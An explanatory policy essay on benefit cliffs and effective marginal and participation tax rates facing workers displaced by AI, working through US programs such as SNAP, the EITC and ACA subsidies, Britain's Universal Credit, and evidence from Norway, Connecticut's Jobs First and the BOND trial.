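# Benefit Cliffs and Effective Marginal Tax Rates in Income Support for Workers Displaced by AI

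## What is an effective marginal tax rate, and how does a benefit cliff arise?

A displaced worker is someone whose job no longer exists, for example because an employer now uses AI software to do the work. The worker may get income support from the government, but most such support shrinks or stops as earnings rise, so a new job adds less to the worker's income than its wage. Suppose an unmarried mother of two has lost an office job to AI, gets $18,000 a year from a support program, and is offered a job at $28,000. Taking the job raises her yearly income by $28,000 if she keeps the whole benefit, by $14,000 if the program reduces the benefit by 50 cents for each dollar she earns, and by $10,000 if the benefit ends the day she starts. Taxes and other benefits also affect how much she gains.

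### Two tax rates for two decisions

The effective marginal tax rate is the share of an extra dollar of earnings that a person loses to taxes and reduced benefits together:

*Effective marginal tax rate = (extra taxes + lost benefits) ÷ extra earnings*

A marginal rate applies to the next dollar earned, regardless of the rate on earlier dollars. The economists Altig and Kotlikoff observe in *A Different Type of Tax Reform* that people often overlook lost benefits, although these matter far more than taxes for low-wage workers. Some official definitions instead leave out taxes, and published figures can differ for this reason alone. For example, *Effective Marginal Tax Rates/Benefit Cliffs*, from ASPE, the policy research office of the US health department, describes the rate as the portion of new earnings lost to benefit reductions.

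The participation tax rate compares having a job with having none. It is the share of the job's whole pay that a person loses by taking it:

*Participation tax rate = (extra taxes, less any tax credits gained, + lost benefits) ÷ pay from the job*

The OECD's *Benefits and wages* (2021) uses the participation tax rate to measure the financial disincentive to enter work. This is the relevant rate for a displaced worker deciding whether to accept a job offer. Once she has the job and her employer offers a raise or more hours, she needs to consider the effective marginal tax rate instead. The two rates can differ greatly.

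### A benefit that stops

Leaving taxes aside for now, suppose the $18,000 program pays in full to anyone who earns up to $30,000 and pays nothing above that. The mother who takes the $28,000 job has $46,000 in all, and her participation tax rate is zero. At $30,000 of earnings she has $48,000. One more dollar of pay ends the benefit and leaves her with $30,001.

She would have to earn $48,000 to be as well off as she is at $30,000, and any job that pays between those amounts leaves her with less. At $31,000 she still has $13,000 more than she would without work, so her participation tax rate is 58%, but she has $17,000 less than she would at $30,000. This is a benefit cliff, a point at which a small rise in earnings ends a benefit and leaves the household with less in total. Economists call it a notch.

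Existing programs have smaller benefit cliffs. The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP) helps about 40 million Americans buy food, and under the standard federal rule it ends when a household's gross income passes 130% of the poverty line. For example, if a family of four earns $41,500 and gets $3,600 a year from SNAP, a $700 raise takes it over the limit and leaves it $2,900 poorer (Georgetown Center on Poverty and Inequality, 2026). The limit changes each year. Since October 1, 2026, it has been $3,575 a month for a family of four, or $42,900 a year, according to the Department of Agriculture's annual update (USDA, *SNAP*, 2026). That raise would no longer take the family over the limit, but the cliff still exists at a slightly higher income.

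States can soften the drop through a rule called broad-based categorical eligibility, which lets them raise the gross income limit to as much as 200% of the poverty line. In 2025, 46 states and territories used the rule, though not all of them set the limit that high. Because SNAP benefits shrink gradually as earnings rise, a family that reaches a higher limit has less left to lose. Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people with low incomes, also has income limits. A family that crosses one loses coverage, and the value of that coverage depends on how ill the family's members are and what other insurance they can get.

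The Atlanta Fed's *From Barrier to Bridge* (2026) uses the term "benefits plateau" for a case between the gentle slope and the cliff, in which a family loses benefits worth most, but not quite all, of a raise. No single extra dollar of earnings causes a large loss, but a plateau can be so long that a worker gets several promotions and ends up with little more to spend. The same household often faces both plateaus and cliffs. In an illustration that the Georgetown Center on Poverty and Inequality adapted from 2020 data, a mother of two in Atlanta has already lost SNAP and her own Medicaid by the time she earns $29,000. Her children lose Medicaid at $53,000, and she loses her child care subsidy at $56,000.

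### A benefit that shrinks

The obvious repair is to withdraw the $18,000 gradually. Three terms describe any such schedule. The guarantee is the amount the program pays to someone with no earnings, here $18,000. The phase-out rate, or taper, is the amount by which the benefit falls for each extra dollar earned. The break-even income is the level of earnings at which the benefit reaches zero. The economist Moffitt (2003), in *The Negative Income Tax and the Evolution of U.S. Welfare Policy*, writes the formula as

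*B = G − tY*

where B is the benefit, G the guarantee, t the phase-out rate and Y earnings. Setting B to zero gives a break-even income of G ÷ t. With a 50% phase-out the $18,000 benefit ends at $36,000 of earnings, and with a 25% phase-out it ends at $72,000.

Total income (earnings plus the benefit, before taxes and other programs) then looks like this:

| Earnings | Full benefit to $30,000, then nothing | 50% phase-out | 25% phase-out |
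| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $0 | $18,000 | $18,000 | $18,000 |
| $20,000 | $38,000 | $28,000 | $33,000 |
| $30,000 | $48,000 | $33,000 | $40,500 |
| $31,000 | $31,000 | $33,500 | $41,250 |
| $36,000 | $36,000 | $36,000 | $45,000 |
| $48,000 | $48,000 | $48,000 | $54,000 |
| $72,000 | $72,000 | $72,000 | $72,000 |

Both phase-outs remove the cliff, but the 50% version does so partly by paying low earners less than the cliff version did. Someone earning $20,000 receives $10,000 less, so a worker below the threshold would have good reason to prefer the cliff version.

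Many programs have an earnings disregard, an amount of earnings they ignore when calculating the benefit. With a disregard of D, the benefit on earnings above D is G − t(Y − D), and the break-even income rises to D + G ÷ t. On the 50% schedule, a $6,000 disregard would let a worker earn $6,000 before the benefit starts to fall, and would raise the break-even income from $36,000 to $42,000. A disregard can also be temporary. According to the Atlanta Fed, Maine ignores all earnings for the first three months of a job that a person starts while on cash welfare. The full phase-out then applies from the fourth month.

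These formulas also show why a program cannot combine a high guarantee, a low phase-out rate and a low cost. With an $18,000 guarantee, cutting the rate from 50% to 25% raises the payment to the mother earning $28,000 from $4,000 to $11,000 and extends payments to everyone earning between $36,000 and $72,000. The government could keep the 25% rate and still end payments at $36,000 only by halving the guarantee to $9,000. It could instead keep the $18,000 guarantee and pay almost no one who works by setting the rate at 100%, but the benefit would then end at $18,000 of earnings, and a job paying less than that would not raise a person's total income.

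Milton Friedman, who popularized the negative income tax (a cash guarantee withdrawn at a set rate as income rises), later suggested a guarantee of $3,600 for a family of four in 1978 dollars, with a 50% rate and a break-even income of $7,200. To limit the cost, he and Rose Friedman proposed in 1980 a guarantee lower than the support then available, and conceded that some families would be worse off.

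By contrast, George McGovern, the Democratic candidate for president in 1972, proposed a plan that promised $1,000 a person with a phase-out rate of one third. For a family of four, the benefit would have run out at $12,000, roughly the median income at the time, so about half the population would have received payments financed by the other half. Jodie Allen, who had worked on President Nixon's welfare plan, recounts this in an Econlib essay and calls the three aims "irreconcilable" as long as the median income stays close to the poverty line. If middle incomes rise far above the guarantee, a low phase-out rate reaches a smaller share of the population and costs relatively less.

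### How the rates stack

So far the mother has had one benefit and no taxes. In 1969 Friedman objected to Nixon's plan because it would have added a negative income tax to the existing programs, and a family in several of them could have faced very high combined rates. A new benefit for workers displaced by AI would raise the same problem unless it replaced those programs.

Two more American programs matter to a displaced worker. Unemployment insurance (UI) replaces part of an eligible worker's lost wage for a limited time. The earned income tax credit (EITC) gives workers a credit that rises with earnings at low incomes, levels off and then phases out. The mother in the example has used up her UI, so the calculation excludes it. At $28,000 she receives the EITC, SNAP and the new benefit with its 50% phase-out, and she pays the ordinary payroll tax.

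A household on SNAP gets the maximum benefit for its size minus 30% of its net income, according to CBPP, a Washington research group. The federal rules in the eCFR's *Income and deductions* subtract 20% of earnings to calculate net income. An extra dollar of wages therefore adds 80 cents to net income and reduces the household's SNAP benefit by 24 cents.

These losses simply add up if SNAP ignores the new benefit. If SNAP counts the benefit as income, the SNAP loss is smaller. An extra dollar of wages adds 80 cents to net income as SNAP calculates it, but the cut in the new benefit subtracts 50 cents, so SNAP falls by 30% of the remaining 30 cents, or 9 cents.

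| Loss on one more dollar of earnings | SNAP ignores the new benefit | SNAP counts it as income |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New benefit, 50% phase-out | 50.00 cents | 50.00 cents |
| Payroll tax | 7.65 cents | 7.65 cents |
| EITC phase-out | 21.06 cents | 21.06 cents |
| SNAP | 24.00 cents | 9.00 cents |
| Effective marginal tax rate | about 103% | about 88% |

At an effective marginal tax rate of 103%, she loses money by working more, even without a cliff. Each of the four schedules would take at most half of an extra dollar on its own, but together they take $1.03.

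Under current law, the expected rate is 88%, because SNAP rules count UI and payments from government programs as income unless a specific exclusion applies. The higher rate would arise only if lawmakers exempted the new benefit, which they might well do out of generosity. Counting the benefit as income reduces the family's monthly SNAP payment at $28,000 of earnings from about $313 to about $213, assuming no deduction for housing costs. With no earnings, the payment falls from $808 to about $423. An exemption would give the family more money at every level of earnings below the break-even point, but the family would gain less from earning more.

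Under the 2026 rules, these programs overlap at $28,000. Her wages put her just above the poverty guideline for a household of three, which is $27,320 according to the Federal Register (2026). Her wages and the remaining $4,000 of the new benefit total $32,000, which is below SNAP's gross income limit for three people of $2,960 a month, or $35,520 a year. For an unmarried parent of two, the EITC phases out between $23,890 and $58,629, according to the IRS's *Rev. Proc. 2025-32* (2025), and the U.S. Code's *Internal Revenue Code* sets the rate at 21.06%. Federal income tax adds nothing at this point, because her standard deduction of $24,150 leaves $3,850 taxable and the child tax credit covers the $385 due.

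Other details can move the total a good deal:

- **Housing costs.** SNAP lets a family deduct housing costs that exceed half of its income after other deductions, up to a cap of $769 a month. Below the cap, this deduction shrinks as wages rise, and SNAP's share goes from 24 cents to 36. The total becomes about 115% if SNAP ignores the new benefit and about 92% if SNAP counts it.
- **Taxing the benefit.** The EITC phases out against adjusted gross income when that is higher than earnings. If the new benefit were taxable, an extra dollar of wages would raise her adjusted gross income by only 50 cents, and the EITC would fall by about 10.5 cents. With SNAP also counting the benefit, the total would be about 77%. Her EITC would be some $840 smaller, however.
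- **A gentler phase-out.** With a 25% rate she would still have $11,000 of the new benefit at $28,000, for a countable income of $39,000. That is over SNAP's federal limit. In a state that uses that limit she would lose SNAP altogether by the time she earned about $23,400, so the milder slope in one program would create a cliff in another.

### Whether to work, and how much

The 103% rate applies only to the next dollar she earns, so it is not a reason to refuse the job. The participation tax rate measures the effect of the whole job by comparing her position at $28,000 with her position at zero earnings. Under the 50% schedule, and with the new benefit excluded from income for SNAP, she loses $14,000 of the new benefit, about $5,900 of SNAP and $2,142 in payroll tax. She gains an EITC of about $6,450 and a child tax credit refund of $3,400, neither of which she could claim without earnings.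 Her net loss in taxes and benefits is about $12,200, or 44% of her earnings. If the new benefit is included in income for SNAP, the rate is about 31%.

The job therefore leaves her roughly $15,800 to $19,200 better off, before accounting for child care, commuting, state taxes and any change in health coverage. Once she is working, longer hours would bring her little or nothing, so she has almost no financial incentive to increase her earnings.

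The jobs available determine whether a worker can choose her hours or only whether to work. Stafford (1985), in *Income-Maintenance Policy and Work Effort*, points out that many jobs, from assembly lines to administrative work, have fixed hours, so in the short run a person can only take the job or leave it. Textbook models assume instead that she chooses her hours freely at a given wage. Displaced workers often face only the choice of whether to take a job, so the participation tax rate deserves more weight than it usually gets.

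Benefits affect both decisions through an income effect and a substitution effect. The income effect is the change in work that comes from having more money when the reward for an extra hour stays the same. A mother with $18,000 coming in can afford to turn down a bad job or work part time. The substitution effect is the change in work that comes from a change in the reward for an extra hour. If an hour of work at $15 adds only $2 to what she can spend, an hour at home costs her only $2. A guarantee with a phase-out has both effects, and both reduce work compared with no program. A payment that never shrank would have only the income effect on recipients, although someone would have to pay the taxes that finance it.

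A lower phase-out rate can lead some people to work more and others to work less. It should increase work among people who are out of work because a 100% rate makes a job pointless. But it also extends the benefit to people who were earning too much to qualify. Under the 50% schedule, a worker earning $45,000 gets no benefit and faces no phase-out. At a 25% rate, she gets $6,750 and loses 25 cents of each further dollar she earns. She has more money and keeps less of her pay for an extra hour, and both effects push her toward working less.

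Moffitt shows that a lower phase-out rate can therefore raise or reduce total work, even if substitution effects always outweigh income effects. He compared phase-out rates of 100% and 75% in simulations for single mothers, with a guarantee of half the poverty line. When he assumed that people respond weakly to incentives, the program reduced weekly work by 0.81 hours at the 100% rate and 0.49 hours at the 75% rate. If people respond strongly, a government would spend more at the lower rate and get less work, because the newly eligible would cut their hours by more than the original recipients added. Under that assumption, the program reduced weekly work by 2.06 hours at the 100% rate and 2.22 hours at the 75% rate.

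## How high are the rates that low earners and displaced workers face now?

Most estimates of the effective marginal tax rate for American low earners fall between 30% and 50%, but about one in ten of the poorest households faces a rate above 70%. Researchers simulate a raise for each household in a survey and use the tax and benefit rules to calculate how much of it the household would keep. Their estimates differ mainly because they choose different households and count different taxes and benefits.

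### The main estimates

*The Marginal Net Taxation of Americans' Labor Supply* (Altig, Auerbach and colleagues, 2025) estimates that one in four households in the poorest fifth faces a rate above 50%, and one in ten faces a rate above 70%. It simulates a $1,000 raise for households in a 2019 survey and adds up the extra taxes and lost benefits over the rest of each household's life. The best-known figure, that one in four low-wage workers faces a rate above 70%, is out of date. It comes from an early version of the study, *Marginal Net Taxation of Americans' Labor Supply*, led by David Altig of the Atlanta Fed, and news outlets repeated it widely.

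Two government offices have made simpler estimates. ASPE published a series of briefs on low-income households in 2019. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which prepares budget estimates for Congress, calculated average rates for 2012 in *CBO Releases a Report on Effective Marginal Tax Rates* (2012) and for 2016 in a report listed on its page *Poverty and Income Security*. RealClearPolicy's *How We Tax the Poor* (2015) describes what the second CBO report counted.

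| Estimate | What counts as a tax | Who | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Altig and colleagues, 2025 | Federal, state and local taxes and lost benefits, over a lifetime | Poorest fifth of households by lifetime resources | A quarter above 50%, a tenth above 70% |
| ASPE, 2019 | Lost benefits, including tax credits | Households with children just above the poverty line | Median of 51% |
| Congressional Budget Office, for 2012 | Income taxes, federal payroll taxes and lost SNAP | Low- and moderate-income workers | Average of 30% |
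| Congressional Budget Office, for 2016 | The same, plus lost health insurance subsidies | Low- and moderate-income workers | Average of 31% |

CBO's averages are lower partly because they leave out housing aid, child care aid and cash welfare, and partly because they cover a much wider group. ASPE's 51% applies to families just above the poverty line, whose EITC and SNAP benefits both shrink as their earnings rise, so it is a poor guide to the rate for low earners in general.

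The poorest workers often face low rates, because the EITC and the child tax credit still grow with their earnings. According to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *It Pays to Work*, CBO found a median rate of only 14% among workers earning less than half the poverty line. Altig and colleagues likewise find that the median rate rises with lifetime resources. They also find that rates vary more widely among the poor, with some households losing almost nothing from a raise and others losing several times the raise.

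All of these estimates are older than the budget law of July 2025, which changed both SNAP and Medicaid.

### A mother of two in Davidson County, Tennessee

In August 2026 the Atlanta Fed published a hypothetical case of a single mother of two in Davidson County, which includes Nashville. She receives SNAP, a federal housing voucher, public health coverage for her children, the EITC and the child tax credit. The Atlanta Fed's chart of her net resources (income plus benefits, minus taxes and expenses) shows both gradual phase-outs and cliffs as her pay rises.

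Under the 2026 federal rules, each benefit behaves differently:

- The EITC shrinks gradually and runs out at $58,629 of earnings.
- SNAP also shrinks gradually but, where the standard federal limit applies, stops at $35,520. If she has no housing deduction, she is still getting about $160 a month at that point, so crossing the limit costs her roughly $1,950 a year.
- The voucher shrinks over a long range, because a tenant generally pays about 30% of her adjusted income toward rent.
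- The children's health coverage stops when the family's income passes the state's limit.
- The child tax credit does not shrink anywhere in this range.

At $28,000 of earnings, she is not close to a cliff, but her effective marginal tax rate is still about 83%. If she earns another dollar, she loses about 53 cents to payroll tax and reductions in SNAP and the EITC, and about 30 cents to a reduction in her voucher. Without the voucher, her rate would be close to ASPE's median for families at this income.

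Rates this high can apply across a wide range of earnings. The National Center for Children in Poverty's *Families Emerging From Poverty* (2025) describes a family of four in New Mexico that raises its earnings by $30,000 from around the poverty line and ends up only $5,000 ahead, which is also an average rate of about 83%.

### Why simulated rates can mislead

The results of simulating one family depend heavily on which benefits the researcher assumes it receives. In *Stranded by the Safety Net* (Bandoch, Dunn and colleagues, 2025), a report from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a right-leaning think tank, a mother of two in North Carolina who receives every benefit in the chart has to earn $70,000 before she is better off than she was at $30,000. Those benefits include both a housing voucher and a child care subsidy, but the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Policymakers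 Often Overstate Marginal Tax Rates for Lower-Income Workers* points out that only a modest minority of low-income households get either one. Without them, it puts the marginal tax rate for some families modestly above the poverty line at around 65% over a fairly narrow range of income, which in its 2014 example was about $18,000 to $25,000 for a family of three.

Many eligible families also never claim some of their benefits, and a family that does not receive SNAP has no SNAP to lose when its earnings rise. Altig and colleagues allow for this by assigning benefits to about as many households as actually receive them. If they assumed that every eligible family claimed every benefit, they would find that more poor households face high rates.

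The size of the raise matters just as much. In an example from Altig and colleagues, an Idaho couple with three children faces a current-year rate of 818%. A $1,000 raise costs them about $8,200, mostly because they lose SNAP. If the same loss came with a $20,000 raise, it would be about 41% of the raise, before counting the other taxes and benefit cuts on the larger sum. The 818% rate is therefore a good reason to turn down a few extra shifts, but not a much better job.

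Most of the published figures also do not measure the participation tax rate, which matters more to a displaced worker with no earnings. Altig and colleagues do report that the disincentive to enter work is particularly high among the poor. *It Pays to Work* stresses that even poor families who receive both cash welfare and housing aid usually have substantially more income if they work. These findings are compatible because a participation tax rate of 50% is high by most standards but still leaves a worker who takes a $28,000 job $14,000 better off.

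A raise may also not reduce benefits right away. In the 31 states that use simplified reporting, a SNAP household does not have to report a raise between reviews unless the raise takes it over the income limit, according to Bandoch and colleagues. A worker in one of these states may keep her full benefit for some months before it falls all at once. The simulated rate would reflect the eventual loss but would be too high for the first few paychecks.

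A raise can also change benefits many years later. Altig and colleagues describe an Ohio couple in their early forties who lose 37% of a $1,000 raise in the current year. Because they lose current benefits, they save less, which later entitles them to more Supplemental Security Income, a federal cash benefit for poor people who are old or disabled. Over their lifetime, the raise brings them about $3,400 in additional net benefits, for a rate of −337%. This case is unusual, and the median lifetime rate is higher than the median current-year rate at every level of resources. I don't expect many workers to base decisions on lifetime rates, since they would need to forecast their own savings and the benefit rules decades ahead.

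### How common are cliffs?

Bandoch and colleagues concede that it is "unclear" how many people meet a benefit cliff in a given year, but they argue that cliffs are a widespread problem because millions of families have earnings in the range where cliffs occur and many of them receive several benefits. In 2019 about 30% of Americans received at least one means-tested benefit. Among children who received any, 67% received two or more.

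ASPE's estimates suggest that few families are near a large benefit cliff at any one time. Only 3% of households with child care subsidies would lose the whole subsidy after a $2,000 raise. About 7% of households on cash welfare, or 100,000 households, faced effective marginal tax rates of 70% or more.

Part of the disagreement is about definitions. Bandoch and colleagues use "benefit cliff" for any case in which someone can lose a substantial amount of benefits by earning more, which includes many plateaus and steep phase-outs. A family that receives several benefits is not necessarily near a cliff in the narrower sense. About 3 million households receive the most common combination, which is SNAP, the EITC, the child tax credit and public health insurance. Their median effective marginal tax rate is 42%, according to the health department analysis that Bandoch and colleagues cite.

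ASPE's 3% is also limited because it is based on a single small raise. A parent whose earnings rise from $25,000 to $60,000 over several years may cross the limits for SNAP, children's health coverage and child care aid one after another. Many families could therefore face a cliff eventually, even if few do in any one year. None of these estimates follows the same families long enough to show how many.

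Where a cliff occurs, deductions can make it larger. Bandoch and colleagues describe a family of four with an income of $3,348 a month, just under the SNAP limit for 2025. With enough deductions for costs such as housing and child care, the family might receive $500 a month in SNAP benefits. If the parents earn $500 more, the family loses the entire benefit.

### Thresholds for workers from middle-income jobs

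A worker who loses a $75,000 office job to AI may never have received SNAP or a housing voucher. If her next job pays $50,000 or $60,000, her income will be above most of the phase-outs that affect a mother earning $28,000. She is more likely to be affected by the income limits for health insurance subsidies and child care aid.

Many displaced workers lose their employer's health plan along with the job and buy insurance on the marketplaces set up under the Affordable Care Act. Federal tax credits pay part of the premium. Enhanced credits, which began in 2021 and expired at the end of 2025, had no upper income limit and capped a household's premium at 8.5% of its income, as USAFacts' *What’s going on with ACA subsidies?* explains.

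The old cutoff at 400% of the poverty line therefore applies again in 2026. It is $62,600 for a single person, according to KFF's *The Average Marketplace Deductible Grew by About $1,000 Per Person in 2026*, and about $107,000 for a family of three, according to the Georgetown Center on Health Insurance Reforms' *Clues in State Data Suggest Declines in Early Marketplace Enrollment Data*.

This cliff can be very large, especially for older workers, whose premiums are higher. Suppose a single worker's plan costs $14,000 a year and she pays about $6,200 of that at an income of $62,600. If her income rises by one more dollar, she loses a subsidy of $7,800. She would then need an income of about $70,400 to be as well off as before, and more after accounting for tax on the extra income.

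The credit depends on income for the whole calendar year, so earnings from before a layoff count toward the limit. A single worker who has earned $50,000 when she is laid off in August can receive only $12,600 more that year, including unemployment benefits, without exceeding it. A well-paid job that starts in October could put her over the limit, and she would then have to repay the credits she had received in advance.

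A few states replace part of the lost subsidy. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Higher Marketplace Premiums Take a Toll on Enrollment and on Marketplace Enrollees* reports that Connecticut gives partial help to people with incomes between 400% and 500% of the poverty line, though so far only for 2026. Massachusetts helps people with incomes up to 400% and will lower that limit to 300% in 2027.

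Child care aid has a similar cutoff. The main federal program sets its limit at 85% of a state's median income, and the Atlanta Fed notes that in many states, families who cross it face a steep benefit cliff. In a 2022 Illinois simulation cited by Bandoch and colleagues, a raise from $54,000 to $55,000 cost a family more than $25,000 in child care benefits. Florida, Maine and Vermont reduce the loss by giving further aid to families above the federal limit. Florida's aid covers families with incomes up to the state median, who pay more of the cost as they earn more.

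Some programs also limit what a recipient can own. These limits matter more to a worker with savings and severance pay than to someone who has been poor for years. Many states apply an asset test to cash welfare, although Colorado and Massachusetts have abolished theirs and nearly 40 states exclude at least one car. Only a handful of states still apply an asset test to SNAP. Marketplace subsidies have no asset test, and neither does Medicaid for most adults below retirement age. Effective marginal tax rates don't include the effect of asset tests, because these tests penalize saving rather than earning, but they can keep a displaced worker out of a program until she has spent most of her savings.

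### What the 2025 budget law changed

The 2025 law added a work requirement to Medicaid. Certain able-bodied, working-age adults without young children must report at least 80 hours a month of work, education or volunteering (ASPE 2026). States must start enforcing the rule by January 1, 2027 and may start sooner, so whether it applies to a worker in late 2026 depends on the state. CBO expects 5.3 million people to lose Medicaid coverage because of the rule, according to the Washington Examiner's *Millions to lose health insurance and food stamps from GOP tax bill*.

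The law extended SNAP's existing work requirement to more people. NOTUS, a news site, reports that homeless people and some young adults who had been in foster care lost their exemptions. The requirement now covers able-bodied adults up to age 64, up from 54. An office worker laid off at 58 can therefore get only three months of SNAP in three years unless she works or trains for 80 hours a month or qualifies for an exemption. CBO expects the changes to the work rules to reduce SNAP recipients by 2.4 million in an average month.

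The law also holds down SNAP benefits by letting the government raise the cost of the food plan on which it bases them only for inflation. The Congressional Budget Office (2025) expects the average monthly benefit in 2034 to be $213 instead of $227. The phase-out rate stays the same, but the benefit starts lower and runs out at a slightly lower income.

These changes can lower a worker's participation tax rate while leaving her worse off. Someone who would lose Medicaid if she didn't work, study or volunteer can now keep it by taking a part-time job of 80 hours a month. The job is worth more to her than it was under the old rules, but only because being out of work has become harder. *How CBO Estimated the Effects of the 2025 Reconciliation Act* (Bart, Falk and Mok, 2026) treats the resources of people who are not working and the reward for an extra hour of work as separate influences on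 how much people work, whereas a participation tax rate combines them.

### Britain's single taper

Britain has tried to deal with stacked phase-outs by merging six benefits, including housing support and tax credits for workers, into one payment, Universal Credit. The payment falls by 55 pence for each extra pound of take-home pay. Parents, and people whose health limits their work, can earn a set amount each month before it starts to fall.

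The 55% Universal Credit taper applies to pay after tax. A worker who pays 20% income tax and 8% National Insurance keeps 72 pence of an extra pound. She then loses 55% of that, or about 40 pence, in Universal Credit and is left with 32 pence. Her effective marginal tax rate is about 68%. It would be 83% if the taper applied to pay before tax.

A single taper can still produce a high rate, and 68% is well above the median for American families with the most common set of benefits. But a single taper keeps the combined phase-out rates of the housing and family parts of the payment from reaching 100% or more, and it makes the loss much easier to predict. Some cliffs and overlaps remain, because local help with council tax phases out separately and Universal Credit has an asset test. A displaced worker with more than £16,000 in savings generally gets no Universal Credit, even with no earnings.

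## Do people work less when benefits phase out or stop?

Some people cut their earnings to stay under a benefit limit, but many others keep earning above it even though they would be better off earning less. Replacing a cliff with a gradual phase-out has had mixed results. In Norway many more disability recipients went to work, while in the United States average earnings did not change.

### How economists look for a response

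One method is to count how many people earn each amount near a threshold. In the earlier example of an $18,000 benefit that stops at $30,000 of earnings, a mother who earns between $30,000 and $48,000 has less in total than she would at $30,000. If everyone knew the rule and could choose their hours freely, nobody would earn in that range. Workers who otherwise would have would earn $30,000 or just below it instead, which economists call bunching. A chart of earnings would have a spike at the threshold and a gap above it.

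A gradual phase-out produces a smaller spike and no gap. Nobody loses money by earning past the point where the phase-out begins, but people keep less of each additional dollar, so some stop there. Economists have also looked for such spikes around the EITC.

To measure the response, researchers estimate how many people would have each level of earnings without the threshold, usually by fitting a smooth curve to the numbers further away from it. They count the surplus of people below the threshold as those who moved there. Some people remain just above the threshold and did not move, although they would have gained by earning either less or more.

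This method misses anyone who responds without landing near the threshold. A mother who turns down a $45,000 job and keeps one at $24,000 has responded to the cliff, but she adds nothing to the spike at $30,000. To detect her response, researchers need to compare people who face different rules. They can compare how much people work before and after a rule changes, and use a group whose rules stayed the same to account for recessions and other events. Random assignment is more reliable because a lottery decides which rules apply to each person, so the groups otherwise differ only by chance.

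### Why people stay where they lose money

In Norway's disability insurance program, recipients could earn up to a threshold without losing any benefits, but those who earned slightly more ended up with less in total. Kostøl and Myhre (2020), in *Labor Supply Responses to Learning the Tax and Benefit Schedule*, estimate that about half of recipients did not adjust their earnings to avoid this loss, although standard models predict that they would. That share was no lower where the loss was larger, so the result fits better with people being unable to change their hours or not knowing about the threshold than with people ignoring small losses.

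A part-time worker may know she would be better off working three fewer hours a week but be unable to cut them because her employer offers only fixed hours.

Many recipients also don't know the rules, and Norway's government accidentally created a way to measure the effect of this. In June 2015, after changing how benefits phased out, it sent a letter explaining the new rules to recipients it expected to earn above the new threshold. It forecast their earnings using their pay from January to May, and random errors in the forecasts meant that some people got the letter while similar people did not.

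The published version of the study (2021) finds that when the share of extra earnings that people could keep rose by 10%, their earnings rose by 0.6% without the letter and 1.5% with it (elasticities of 0.06 and 0.15). The estimated increase for people who face no obstacles is 3%. Lack of information explains at least 30% of the shortfall, so fixed hours and other obstacles may explain most of it.

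Teaching people the rules does not necessarily make them work more. In the 2020 version, the letter told people how much of their benefit they would lose by earning more. Over the rest of the year, their employment rate fell by 17% relative to people who did not get the letter. People may therefore work less when a government explains a high phase-out rate clearly than when it explains it badly.

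Fear of losing eligibility can also keep people from taking a better-paid job. Under the ordinary rules of Social Security Disability Insurance (SSDI), the US program for workers who become disabled, a recipient can try working for nine months and keep her benefit. For the next three years, the government suspends her benefit in any month when she earns more than a set limit. After that, a single month of earnings above the limit ends her entitlement. A better-paid job can therefore be a bad risk if she doubts it will last.

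### A cliff at the poverty line in Connecticut

In 1996 and early 1997, evaluators in Connecticut randomly assigned 4,803 women who were on welfare or applying for it to either the old cash program or a new one called Jobs First. Under the old program, a woman with two children and no earnings received $543 a month. She could usually earn $90 a month before the benefit began to shrink. Each additional dollar she earned reduced it by 73 cents, so it reached zero when she earned about $834 a month.

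Jobs First ignored all earnings up to the federal poverty line, which was $1,111 a month for her family, and withdrew the whole grant above it. At $800 of earnings, she received about $25 under the old program and $543 under Jobs First. At $1,112, she received nothing. She would have had to earn $1,654 to be as well off as she was at $1,111, and more to make up for the food stamps she lost at the same point.

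This cliff is not visible in the earnings records. Over the first seven quarters, the number of women at each earnings level fell smoothly as earnings rose past the poverty line, with no spike below the line and no gap above it. From these records alone, a researcher might conclude that the women had not responded to the cliff.

Kline and Tartari (2015), in *Bounding the Labor Supply Responses to a Randomized Welfare Experiment*, use the comparison group to show that many women responded to Jobs First. Some women would have earned more than the poverty line and stayed off welfare under the old rules. Jobs First left that option unchanged, and the only alternative it made more attractive to them was to earn less and claim the grant. So if fewer women in the Jobs First group than in the comparison group earned above the poverty line without welfare, the difference must come from women who cut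 their earnings.

On this reasoning, at least 28% of the women who would have earned above the line without welfare cut their earnings to qualify, or at least 20% after allowing for sampling error. The true share could be higher, because Jobs First may also have moved other women into jobs paying above the line, which would have offset some of the drop in the number of women earning that much.

Many of the earnings cuts were large. Among women who would have earned more than 120% of the poverty line, at least 17% cut their earnings below it, again after allowing for sampling error. These women may have been unable to set their hours precisely but able to choose a lower-paid or part-time job. That would explain why so many responded without producing a spike.

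Jobs First also brought into work at least 14% of the women who would not have worked under the old program. These opposite responses left average earnings almost unchanged. Jobs First enforced work requirements more strictly than the old program, so its generous treatment of earnings can't fully explain why these women went to work. But the work requirements don't explain why women who would otherwise have been working and not on welfare cut their earnings.

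Some recipients hid part of their pay. State payroll records show that some women on Jobs First earned well above the limit, and Kline and Tartari conclude that the stricter work rules led some women to take jobs and under-report their wages. In about a quarter of welfare cases in a similar California program, the earnings reported to the welfare agency were lower than those in state wage records. A researcher who relied on the agency's figures would mistake some hidden earnings for reduced work.

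### Replacing a cliff with a phase-out

Norway and the United States have both tried replacing the cliff in disability insurance with a gradual phase-out. Before 2005, a typical Norwegian recipient whose earnings passed the threshold lost about 20% of her disposable income at once. The government then replaced this drop with a phase-out that reduced benefits by 60% of earnings above the threshold. The new rule covered only people awarded disability insurance before January 1, 2004. The government chose that date retroactively, so nobody could have rushed an application to qualify.

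In *Financial incentives and disability rates*, Kostøl and Mogstad compare people whose awards came just before and just after the cutoff date. After three years, the new rule had raised labor force participation among recipients aged 18 to 49 by as much as 8.5 percentage points, compared with a baseline of only 3.4% in the comparison group. The rule had no detectable effect on recipients aged 50 to 61.

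The effect took time to develop. According to NBER's *Do Financial Incentives Induce Disability Insurance Recipients to Return to Work?*, it was only three points in the first year, possibly because recipients needed time to find jobs. The program also cost the government 3.5% to 5% less, mainly because recipients who went to work drew smaller benefits. This saving leaves out the cost of any new applicants the rule might attract, which the study could not measure because the rule covered only existing recipients.

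The American test, the Benefit Offset National Demonstration (BOND), was a randomized trial with a sample of nearly one million disability recipients, according to Abt Global's *Benefit Offset National Demonstration (BOND) Special Topics Papers*. People in the treatment group lost $1 of benefits for every $2 they earned above the earnings limit, instead of losing the whole benefit. One part of the trial covered a nationally representative group, and another covered volunteers, who were more likely to use the new rule.

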